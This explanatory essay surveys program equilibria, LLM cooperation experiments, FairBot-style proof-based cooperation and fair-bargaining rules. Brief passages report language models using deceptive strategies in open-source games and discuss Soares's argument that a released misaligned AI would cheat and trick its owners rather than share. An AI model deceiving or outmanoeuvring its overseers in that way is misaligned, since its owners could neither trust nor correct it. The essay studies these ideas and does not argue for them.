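Among the other models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but never at 100 per cent. In one explanation at 100 per cent, it answered as a causal decision theorist would answer Hofstadter, arguing that both players reason identically, that defecting is better whatever the other does, and that both will therefore defect.

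In a four-option version of the Traveler's Dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash responded to the similarity score much as it had in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemma 4 31B chose the cooperative option only at 100 per cent similarity, and then only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Does similarity make Ben's choice depend on Ana's?

A high similarity score may help Ana predict Ben's choice, but it doesn't show that his choice would change if hers did. Kundu and colleagues accept that a causal decision theorist who sees the score as a mere correlation will defect however high the score is. They offer their model as a description of how language models behave and don't try to settle whether that behaviour is rational.

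The score may not even be evidence about the choice at hand. In another test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which the models had no part in producing. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated on the basis of these scores. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated them as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent.

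Spohn anticipated the causal objection and admitted that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", since Ana's choice can't cause Ben's while his causes hers. He replied that their choices may be linked by a common cause, such as something in the past that shaped how both players see their situation, without either choice affecting the other. He added that the players are free to break this link and defect, or to maintain it and cooperate. A common cause could explain how the correlation arises, but a causal theorist will ask why Ana shouldn't break the link if doing so won't change Ben's choice.

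Even someone who accepts evidential reasoning may find little use for it. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld imagines twenty people who are told that they think alike. Each can either give each of the others $2 or take $5 for herself. If Ana's decision to give raises her estimate of the chance that each of the other nineteen will give by just over 13 percentage points, she expects to gain more than the $5 she gives up. But Oesterheld thinks people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, and that such reasoning has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth.

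Oesterheld and colleagues give a stronger reply by considering the principals' decision instead of the agents'. When Ana lowers her policy's threshold, she changes the number that Ben's policy receives, which causes his policy to defect more often. A principal who follows CDT can therefore submit a cooperative policy without treating a correlation as a causal effect.

This reply works only if the score responds to changes in how the policies play the game. If Ana and Ben's score came from a personality test, Ana could submit a policy that gave the same answers on the test and then chose 6, and Ben's policy would still choose 7. The reply also doesn't help an agent who learns the score after it is fixed, as the language models did, because nothing the agent then decides can change what the other agent sees.

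## Different goals and programs that can read each other

A similarity score gives a policy a single number about its opponent. At the other extreme, each program receives the other's complete source code before it acts. Suppose Ana and Ben each write a program to play one prisoner's dilemma. They each get 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one program defects, its author gets 3 and the other gets 0. Ana and Ben each care only about their own payoff, and they write their programs separately.

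Each player chooses a program to submit. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can gain by changing only their own program. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect form an equilibrium, but Tennenholtz (2004) proved in *Program Equilibrium* that two programs that cooperate with each other can also form one.

### Cooperating with an exact match

Tennenholtz used the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a text file that other programs can read. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If Ana and Ben both submit it, they each get 2. If Ben submits anything else, Ana's program defects and he gets at most 1.

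Howard and McAfee had each found this solution in the 1980s. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. The program's instructions don't mention payoffs or what Ben wants, so goals matter only when the programs' authors decide what to submit.

CliqueBot is fragile. Suppose Ana adds a comment, a line that the computer ignores, saying "written by Ana", and Ben adds one saying "written by Ben". The two programs still follow the same rule, but their texts no longer match, so both defect. Critch (2016) makes this point with a changed comment in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Even the inventors' programs would have defected against each other, since Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC and McAfee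 as a formula in mathematical logic.

Under FDT the comments would make no difference, because both programs still compute the same function. An author could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable variants, but she would have to anticipate every program she wanted it to cooperate with.

### Cooperating with a proof

Ana would do better with a program that cooperates with any program that will cooperate back, however it is written. Her program could run Ben's to see what it does, but if Ben's program begins by running hers, neither ever finishes.

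According to the blog post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cousin_it, who later proposed the boundary at shared goals, published a way around this in 2010. His program, now called FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, which turns a claim about what a program does into a claim about numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

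It is harder to see what two FairBots do, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system that includes Peano arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. If □φ means "φ has a proof" and ⊢ means "the system proves", the theorem is

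$$\text{if } \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } \vdash \varphi$$

According to Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway.

Now suppose Ana and Ben write their own FairBots in different programming languages. Let *A* be the statement "Ana's program cooperates with Ben's" and *B* the statement "Ben's program cooperates with Ana's". LaVictoire and colleagues prove that both cooperate as follows:

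1. Ana's program cooperates if it can prove that Ben's does, so if *B* has a proof, *A* is true. Similarly, if *A* has a proof, *B* is true.
2. If both *A* and *B* have proofs, then both are true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" can extract a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
4. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then "*A* and *B*" is true.
5. Peano arithmetic can itself prove step 4, because the earlier steps use only the two source codes and basic facts about proofs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*".

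Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Their texts don't have to match, and they can even use different axioms, provided that the two axiom systems have enough in common. Ben also has no reason to switch programs. Ana's FairBot will cooperate with a new program only if that program cooperates too, so he can get at most 2.

Löb's theorem can also lead to defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot. The same five steps apply, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

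The outcome of FairBot against CupodBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. If we swap the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, each program becomes the other, and any proof about them becomes an equally long proof about the swapped versions. So the two programs must make opposite choices when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot's author gets 0 because her program cooperates when it finds no proof that its opponent will defect.

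### Exploiting an unconditional cooperator

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, when it could earn 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things: that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot, and that the other program defects against DefectBot. The payoffs are as follows, with the row program's first:

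| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes the second test. The first test then creates the same loop as between two FairBots, so both programs again cooperate by Löb's theorem.

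PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for the second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot will defect, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. This requires Peano arithmetic to be consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds "Peano arithmetic is consistent" as an axiom for this test.

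LaVictoire and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that it isn't unfair to exploit a program that always cooperates. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends. If she cared about the virus's welfare, her payoffs would be different and she would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

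### Limits on the search

A real FairBot can't search through infinitely many proofs, so its author has to set a limit, such as proofs of at most *k* symbols. Two limited FairBots still cooperate if *k* is large enough, because of a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for proofs of limited length. As in the five steps above, the proof uses what a successful search would imply. It therefore doesn't have to follow Ana's search into Ben's, Ben's back into Ana's, and so on without end, which wouldn't fit into any finite proof.

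The search is still far too large to run in practice. Duclaux and colleagues determine what such programs do by proving theorems about them. They check these theorems with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

PrudentBot is harder to limit because it needs a proof that another program's search fails, and that proof may have to be longer than any proof in the search. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that, when playing against itself, searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof would be of something false. So there is no such proof, the search fails and the program defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same limit, this one would yield a short enough proof that the program defects, which contradicts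 the fact that no such proof exists.

LaVictoire and colleagues wrote that, with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for programs with limited searches. That claim now looks too confident for PrudentBot. A programmer could allow longer proofs in its second test, but Duclaux and colleagues found that whether the same limit is enough for both tests depends on an unsolved problem about how long a proof of consistency has to be.

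### Running the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of simulating the opponent and used chance to stop the programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move.

Suppose Ana and Ben both submit this program with ε set at 1 per cent. Ana's program will probably simulate Ben's, which will probably simulate Ana's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 1 per cent chance of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain ends after 99 simulations on average. Every earlier program then copies that cooperation, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's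 last move.

If Ben switches to a program that defects with probability *d*, he gains *d* on average from his own defections. Ana's program copies his 99 per cent of the time, so it cooperates less often by 0.99*d*, and each time it cooperates is worth 2 to him. His payoff is therefore

$$2 + d - 2(0.99d) = 2 - 0.98d$$

He is worse off the more often he defects. The protection costs Ana very little, since against DefectBot she gets 0.99 instead of 1.

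Ana's program can run Ben's without understanding it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this a practical advantage over FairBot, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. But Oesterheld's program shares FairBot's weakness of cooperating with CooperateBot.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether the two approaches are compatible, and they are. Suppose Ana submits FairBot and Ben submits the simulating program. Ana's program cooperates if it can prove that Ben's is certain to cooperate. If Ana's program cooperates, Ben's is certain to cooperate too, either outright or by copying. So if the statement "Ben's program is certain to cooperate" has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it does have a proof.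 Both programs therefore cooperate, although they use different methods.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program randomly choose how many levels of simulation to run. Each program then controls the random numbers that its simulated programs receive, so that each runs fewer levels.

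### When one side can pay to look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. Suppose Ana is considering letting a company's AI system manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts the company and it cooperates, each gains $25,000. If she trusts it but it has told the system to steal, she loses $100,000 and it gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, the company is likely to cheat in every equilibrium, so Ana walks away.

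Now suppose Ana can pay $7,000 to test a copy of the system and find out what it will do. If the company cheats with probability *d*, testing saves her $100,000 × *d* on average compared with trusting blindly. In the new equilibrium this saving equals the cost of the test, so *d* is 7 per cent. Ana trusts the company blindly one time in six and tests first the rest of the time. Cheating therefore earns the company an average of $150,000/6 = $25,000, the same as cooperating. On average, Ana gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

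If the test gets cheaper, Ana still tests five times in six, but the company cheats less. If a test costs more than $20,000, this equilibrium disappears. The equilibrium in which she walks away remains whenever testing costs anything, so even a cheap test doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate.

In another example, both players are worse off when one can simulate the other. Ana proposes a business to Ben that will earn them 100 each. If he accepts, he protects the money with a four-letter password. Ana could steal it by guessing the password, which would give her 200 and leave him with −10. But there are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess sends her to prison, which is worth −999 to her. She therefore doesn't guess, and Ben can safely accept. If she could easily simulate him choosing the password, she would steal the money. Ben would expect this and turn her down, so neither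 would earn the 100. Ana would be better off if everyone knew that she couldn't simulate him.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulated agent can't tell it from reality. They acknowledge that a company could hand over fake source code or change the program afterwards.

### Seeing only part of a program

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. Ana's program receives a probability for each program Ben might have submitted, rather than his code. It cooperates if Ben's program is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with.

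They proved that such information is useless if each author can always change what a program does without changing what the other program learns about it. The only stable outcomes are then the Nash equilibria of the original game, which here means mutual defection. A fixed list of test cases has this weakness if the real game isn't on the list, as did a similarity score from a personality test. In experiments with eight programs, more information generally allowed more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges where the programs knew little about each other.

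Learning systems usually adjust numerical settings instead of choosing among complete programs. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, model this by having each player choose one number, θ. The probability that Ana's program cooperates rises with

$$\theta_{\text{Ana}} + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{Ben}}$$

where γ measures how strongly it responds to Ben's number. His program responds to hers in the same way. Suppose both numbers start at zero, so each program cooperates half the time, and Ana raises hers slightly. Cooperating more often costs her 1 for each unit of extra probability. It also makes Ben's program more likely to cooperate by γ times as much, which is worth 2γ to her. She therefore gains when γ is above one half. In general, if mutual cooperation pays *R*, mutual defection *P*, lone defection *T* and lone cooperation *S*, the threshold is

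$$\gamma^* = \frac{T+P-R-S}{R+T-P-S}$$

provided that the denominator is positive.

This result covers only small changes near the starting point. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks also learn how strongly to respond to each other, those that started with no response didn't reliably learn to cooperate. Networks that started above the threshold did much better.

Language models can write these programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models submit programs over repeated games. An opponent may not understand a program even when it can read it, and the models used deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

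### The folk theorem

CliqueBot's method can stabilise many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome of independent (possibly random) strategies that gives each player at least her minimax payoff. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after an older result about repeated games that they knew before anyone published it.

The program in Tennenholtz's proof contains a target strategy and a punishment for each player. If all the players' program texts match, the program plays its author's target strategy. If one player's text differs, the program plays the punishment for that player, which holds her to her minimax payoff. In Ana and Ben's game, this payoff is 1 and the punishment is to defect.

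Suppose the target is that Ana always cooperates and Ben cooperates 60 per cent of the time. Ana then gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, while Ben gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. If either submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. This unequal arrangement is therefore a program equilibrium, as are mutual cooperation at 2 each and mutual defection at 1 each. If Ana submits a program for mutual cooperation and Ben submits one for the arrangement that favours him, the texts don't match and they get 1 each.

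People who want the same outcome can still submit programs that fail to achieve it. Ana and Ben may both want mutual cooperation, but if Ana submits FairBot and Ben submits CliqueBot, both programs defect. CliqueBot defects because the programs' texts differ, and FairBot defects because it finds no proof that CliqueBot will cooperate. Letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible, but Ana and Ben still have to choose compatible programs. They also need a way to choose among outcomes that divide the gains differently.

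Other researchers have proved folk theorems for different kinds of program. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allows general computation but reduces payoffs the longer the programs run. Cooper and colleagues found that if programs that simulate each other share a source of random numbers, they can achieve any feasible outcome that gives every player more than her minimax payoff. Without a shared source, they can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. A player who defects only some of the time may escape punishment by defecting when the others' simulations show her cooperating.

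Competition might select among the equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common. With eight programs, including the limited FairBot, the possible equilibria ranged from full cooperation to full defection, but every population they started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. In most of these populations, FairBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a program similar to tit for tat. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

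This result is encouraging, but it depends on which programs the researchers included. None of the eight programs acts at random, so competition between them could not have produced the arrangement in which Ben cooperates 60 per cent of the time.

### Facts about a program instead of a shared function

The FDT twins cooperated because one function produced both their choices. Two FairBots can cooperate without sharing a function or a goal, because each one's choice depends only on what the other will do against it. Changing one program can cause the other to act differently, as with policies that receive a similarity score, so a causal decision theorist who expects Ben to submit FairBot can submit it too.

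Some program equilibria depend on the programs resembling each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* puts CliqueBot in this group, along with a program that cooperates if its own cooperation implies that the opponent will cooperate. It puts FairBot and Oesterheld's simulating program in a different category.

FDT is useful for an agent whose code others can inspect. LaVictoire and colleagues compare the game to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor corresponds to the program that reads the code. Suppose that Ana plays in person as an FDT agent, and that Ben's FairBot can read and analyse her decision function. If she supposes that her function returns "cooperate", she must also suppose that FairBot proves this and cooperates, which gives her 2. If she supposes that it returns "defect", FairBot defects and she gets 1. She therefore cooperates, even though FairBot doesn't run her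 function or have any goals. She defects against CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, because CooperateBot's choice doesn't depend on hers.

This works only if FairBot can analyse her. If her reasoning is too complicated for FairBot to prove that she will cooperate, it defects even if she would have cooperated, so she does better to defect too.

In the original prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist can say that defecting is best whatever Ben does. Choosing a program to submit is harder because no program is best against everything Ben might submit. Whichever program Ana chooses, Ben could have submitted one that cooperates only with the exact text of a different program. Ana would then get at most 1, but submitting that other program would have earned her at least 2.

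## Dividing a gain between agents with different goals

Programs that read each other can sustain many agreements, but Ana and Ben may still want different ones. Suppose a shop will sell them a ten-litre drum of paint very cheaply if they first agree how to share it. Each litre is worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben, but Ben can't use more than five litres. If they don't agree, neither gets any paint.

If Ana and Ben make no deal, their utilities are (0, 0), with Ana's written first. The best deals run from (0, 10), where Ben takes his five litres and the rest goes to waste, to (5, 10), where each takes five litres. From there they run in a straight line to (10, 0), where Ana takes the whole drum. Along that line, each extra litre for one is a litre less for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes a 1954 lecture in which the philosopher Richard Braithwaite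 argued that many questions about distributive justice have the same structure.

### Two fair ways to share the drum

In 1950 John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, proposed that bargainers choose the deal with the highest product of their utilities, measured from what they get without a deal. If Ana takes *x* litres, and *x* is at least 5, the product is

$$x(20-2x)$$

This is highest when *x* is 5. The Nash solution is therefore (5, 10), or half the drum each.

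In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each person should get the same fraction of the most she could hope for. Ana and Ben can each hope for a utility of at most 10, so their utilities have to be equal. Solving *x* = 20 − 2*x* gives Ana 6⅔ litres and Ben 3⅓, and each gets a utility of about 6.67.

Neither rule wastes paint, and neither depends on the scale of anyone's utility function. They differ in how the shares change when the possible deals change, and this gives each person an argument. Suppose Ben could use all ten litres. Both rules would then give each person five. If Ben then finds out that he can use only five, he loses only deals that nobody was going to choose. His share stays the same under Nash's rule, but it shrinks under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule because the most he could hope for has fallen from 20 to 10. Ben can reasonably ask why losing those deals should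 reduce his share.

Ana can compare the real drum with a case in which Ben can use all ten litres but each is worth only 1 to him. Both rules would choose (5, 5) in that case. Better deals are possible with the real drum, but Nash's rule gives the whole improvement to Ben, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule makes both better off.

They can't settle this by making their gains equal, because, as Grillo (2026) points out, that requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Ben could halve all his numbers without changing what he wants, but equal gains would then mean five litres each instead of 6⅔ for Ana. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) instead tries to derive a rule from the psychological finding that people notice changes in proportion to what they already have. Its bargainers reach the Nash solution if they are equally sensitive to changes, and an asymmetric version of it if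 they are not.

If Ana uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Ben uses the Nash solution, they ask for a total of 11⅔ litres and get nothing. If they swapped rules, they would leave 1⅔ litres in the drum.

### Why FDT doesn't choose between the rules

As an FDT agent, Ana can suppose that her function returns "ask for 6⅔ litres", but she then needs to know what Ben will ask for. If his program is unrelated to hers, his request stays the same whatever she supposes, so she has to rely on her probabilities for what it will be. She should ask for five litres if she expects him to ask for five, and 6⅔ if she expects him to ask for 3⅓. Any pair of requests that adds up to the whole drum, with no more than five litres for Ben, is a Nash equilibrium. FDT's formula doesn't specify how much Ben ought to get, so two agents can apply it correctly and both get nothing.

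If a fair draw were going to assign Ana's and Ben's positions to two clones, the clones could do as the guard and the inmate did and choose the division with the highest average, which is five litres each. Ana and Ben face no draw, so they would first have to agree on a scale for comparing their numbers. If Ben halves his numbers, every division from (5, 10) to (10, 0) has the same total. If he divides them by four, the total is highest when Ana takes everything.

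Demski makes a related criticism in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. A UDT agent coordinates with itself by choosing a policy as if from behind a veil of ignorance. Two agents who each do this have no reason to expect to be behind the same veil, because they may have different prior probabilities and have set aside any experience that might have brought their beliefs closer together.

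In the comments, cousin_it said he didn't think there was a best player of multiplayer games. Another commenter supported this by arguing that if a game has several Nash equilibria and players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on whom you face. Demski replied that a lone agent also has no strategy that is best in every environment, but does have one that is best given its uncertainty. He wanted something equally satisfying for games.

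The claim from the 2018 exchange that there is no theory of unilateral decision making once utilities differ is therefore partly right. Ana can decide alone how much to ask for once she has probabilities about Ben. But her decision theory doesn't give Ben, who has a different rule and different probabilities, a reason to ask for an amount compatible with hers.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

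Agents that disagree about what is fair can still avoid losing the whole gain from cooperating. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) considers four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma between agents who can read each other's code. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Suppose the other agent offers you a deal worth 9 to you and 14 to itself. Accepting would get you 1 more than mutual defection, but if you are known to accept such deals, nobody will offer you 12. Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse. He would accept 10 for himself and 11 for the other agent, though, because the other agent then does worse than if it had agreed to 12 each. His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

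Armstrong suggested a simpler rule in the comments, under which each person gets the share the other considers fair. Ana would get five litres and Ben 3⅓, so the paint would be worth 5 to her and 6.67 to him. Neither can gain by exaggerating, because each person's idea of fairness affects only what the other gets. But for the same reason, Ana loses nothing by giving Ben less out of spite, or by threatening to. Under Yudkowsky's principle, Ben has to lose something with each step away from what Ana considers fair, so he has a reason not to exaggerate.

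A later version uses probabilities. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, takes it from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky and applies it to the ultimatum game. One player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. If the responder thinks $5 is fair, she accepts lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer can't gain by making them:

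| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of accepting | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | Certain | $5 |
| $4 | $6 | Just under 5/6 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | Just under 5/7 | $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | Just under 5/9 | $0.56 |

In every row after the first, the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer. A commenter suggested accepting with a probability equal to the fraction offered, which also makes $5 the best offer. But that rule accepts $4 only 40 per cent of the time, while Samin's accepts it about 83 per cent of the time, so it wastes more money without giving any more protection against unfair offers. In his passage in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, Yudkowsky explains that the aim isn't retaliation, since an unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

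The method also works in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Samin's example, a crash costs 100, and a driver who holds firm while the other swerves gets 5. If you think 2 each is fair and the other driver has committed to holding firm, you swerve 97 per cent of the time. The other driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than 2. You also avoid most of the crashes that never giving in would cause.

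Ana and Ben can use this rule for the paint. If Ben proposes five litres each, his share would be worth 10 to him, but Ana thinks it should be worth 6.67, so she accepts just under two-thirds of the time. If Ana proposes 6⅔ litres for herself, Ben thinks her share should be worth only 5 to her, so he accepts just under three-quarters of the time. They therefore lose the drum about a third of the time in the first case and a quarter in the second, because they honestly disagree about which of two good rules to use. Armstrong's rule would do at least as well for them in both cases, provided that neither was spiteful.

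The commenters found a weakness in bargaining over several rounds. Suppose a responder won't consider a second unfair offer after rejecting the first. A proposer can then open with $9 for himself, which she accepts about half the time, and offer an even split if she refuses. He averages about $7 and she about $3. One answer was that she should reject all his early offers and explain her rule before using it. But then she can't easily respond to someone who improves an offer for a good reason, such as having learned that the goods are worth more.

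Another commenter asked whether anyone could derive this behaviour mathematically from a version of FDT, and someone recalled Yudkowsky calling that an open problem. The rule still needs a fair division as its input, which is why Yudkowsky's earlier post assumed a "magical" definition of one.

### An oracle that picks the equilibrium

Some researchers hoped that the right outcome would follow from how agents predict one another. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. An agent with such an oracle can treat the other players as part of the world she is predicting. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses a reflective oracle to construct a Nash equilibrium in which, informally, each player assumes that the others are playing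 best responses.

This derives a piece of game theory from decision theory, but different reflective oracles can lead to different equilibria. *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* (2017) proposes using only those whose outcomes can't be improved for one of the players involved without harming another. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. Any probability is consistent with this, so an ordinary reflective oracle might lead to mutual defection, but a cooperative oracle would lead both players to cooperate with certainty. Demski suggested using cooperative oracles to steer players to the better Nash equilibrium in games like the one with two buttons. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding such equilibria.

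*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* applies the idea to fairness. Each player specifies the outcomes in which she doesn't feel exploited. From the outcomes acceptable to everyone, the oracle then picks one that can't be improved for one player without harming another. In one example, full cooperation gives two players 1 each, but each thinks that she deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each will accept less than 1.1 if the other's share also falls, by 0.1 for each unit that she goes without. If both get *u*, the best outcome they both accept satisfies

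$$u = 0.8 - 0.1(1.1 - u)$$

so each gets about 0.77. They lose almost a quarter of what they could have had, but neither has rewarded the other's greed.

In another example, one player always cooperates and considers that fair, while the other objects only to getting less than her opponent. Both accept every outcome in which the first player cooperates, and none of these is better for both than any other, so the oracle chooses arbitrarily. The oracle would also have to choose arbitrarily how to divide the paint, because every division along the line from (5, 10) to (10, 0) is an equilibrium and none is better for both. A preference for better equilibria therefore rules out wasting paint but can't determine who gets it. The introduction to cooperative oracles acknowledges that the problem of defining what is fair to you is "still wide open".

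There is also the technical problem that for every program with a utility function, some other program has the opposite one, so no outcome can be improved without making some program worse off. Cooperative oracles deal with this by ignoring outsiders whose behaviour the players don't ask about. A commenter on *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima* pointed out that this solution is fragile. In the commenter's example, a hostile third player has to give one of the other two an extra 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility and can choose which. Because she affects their payoffs, her preferences count, and mutual defection is again as acceptable as mutual cooperation.

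Fixing this would not answer cousin_it's complaint that such an oracle imposes a solution from above. Before the work on FairBot and PrudentBot came out, he had predicted that it would produce many solutions and no single best one, and he later felt he had been right. In a comment on Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, he added that nobody could yet even formalise trade between agents that have different source code and rely only on reasoning about each other. Demski also thought it quite likely that there would be many solutions and no single best one, though he had become more hopeful.

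They also disagree about what would count as success. Demski would like game theory to be an application of decision theory, with no special principles for reasoning about other agents. One reply to him was that game theory needs no such principles, because it applies even to players who don't reason at all, such as the three mating types of the side-blotched lizard. On this view, game theory limits what any decision theory can achieve, because one player's reasoning can't determine what the others do. The paint example supports this reply, because if Ana followed any theory that required her to insist on 6⅔ litres, she would fail against a Ben who insisted on five.

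### Agents with no reason to be generous

Agents who follow FDT cooperate only when cooperating gets them more of what they want. People sometimes expect them to be considerate towards one another because they cooperate with their twins, which Soares thinks is a misunderstanding. If someone offers an FDT agent Newcomb's two boxes but has filled them without trying to predict her, she takes both. She also defects against an opponent like CooperateBot, unless she expects to meet many other agents who would punish her for defecting.

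Soares applies this to the hope that an AI system with alien goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would leave humanity a share of the universe in return for its release. Suppose its owners estimate a 50 per cent chance that it will hand over half the universe, and release it because that is better than their alternatives. Because they are guessing, they would also have released a system that planned to cheat, so the system gets twice as many paperclips by keeping everything. It would have a reason to share only if its owners' decision depended on what this particular system was going to do, as FairBot's choice depends on a proof about its opponent. He doubts that people could understand such a system well enough, and expects that it would find a way to trick them.

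So following the same decision theory doesn't give Ana or Ben a reason to concede any paint. Ana should concede a litre only if doing so gets her something, such as a better chance that Ben will agree.

Soares also expects such agents to ignore threats, as in the blackmail dilemma, so that nobody gains by making them. But this is a prediction about how other agents will respond, and they are making the same kind of prediction.

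### Racing to commit

Suppose Ana can ask for five litres or refuse to accept fewer than nine, and Ben can insist on five or settle for one. Ana's payoff comes first:

| | Ben insists on 5 litres | Ben settles for 1 litre |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana asks for 5 litres** | 5, 10 | 5, 2 |
| **Ana insists on 9 litres** | 0, 0 | 9, 2 |

This is a game like Chicken. Ana does better by insisting if the chance that Ben will settle is above 5/9, and Ben does better by insisting if the chance that Ana will ask for five is above 1/5. If each thinks the other is likely enough to give way, both insist and get nothing. This can happen even when their beliefs are accurate. In one equilibrium, the two chances are exactly 5/9 and 1/5, and they lose the paint 4/9 × 4/5 of the time, or about 36 per cent.

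Each agent would like to commit first, so that the other has to take the commitment as given. Demski argues that a UDT agent always tries to do this, because it chooses its policy before observing anything, including what others have decided. It can bully an opponent that simply responds to its policy. But when two UDT agents meet, both choose without observing the other's decision. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each agent has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing an act, yet has an incentive to spend less time thinking about it.

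In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) distinguishes problems in which agents agree on a better outcome and only need a way to reach it from problems in which they want different efficient outcomes. Programs that read each other's code can solve the first kind. Being more capable doesn't obviously help with the second, because the obstacle is the other agent.

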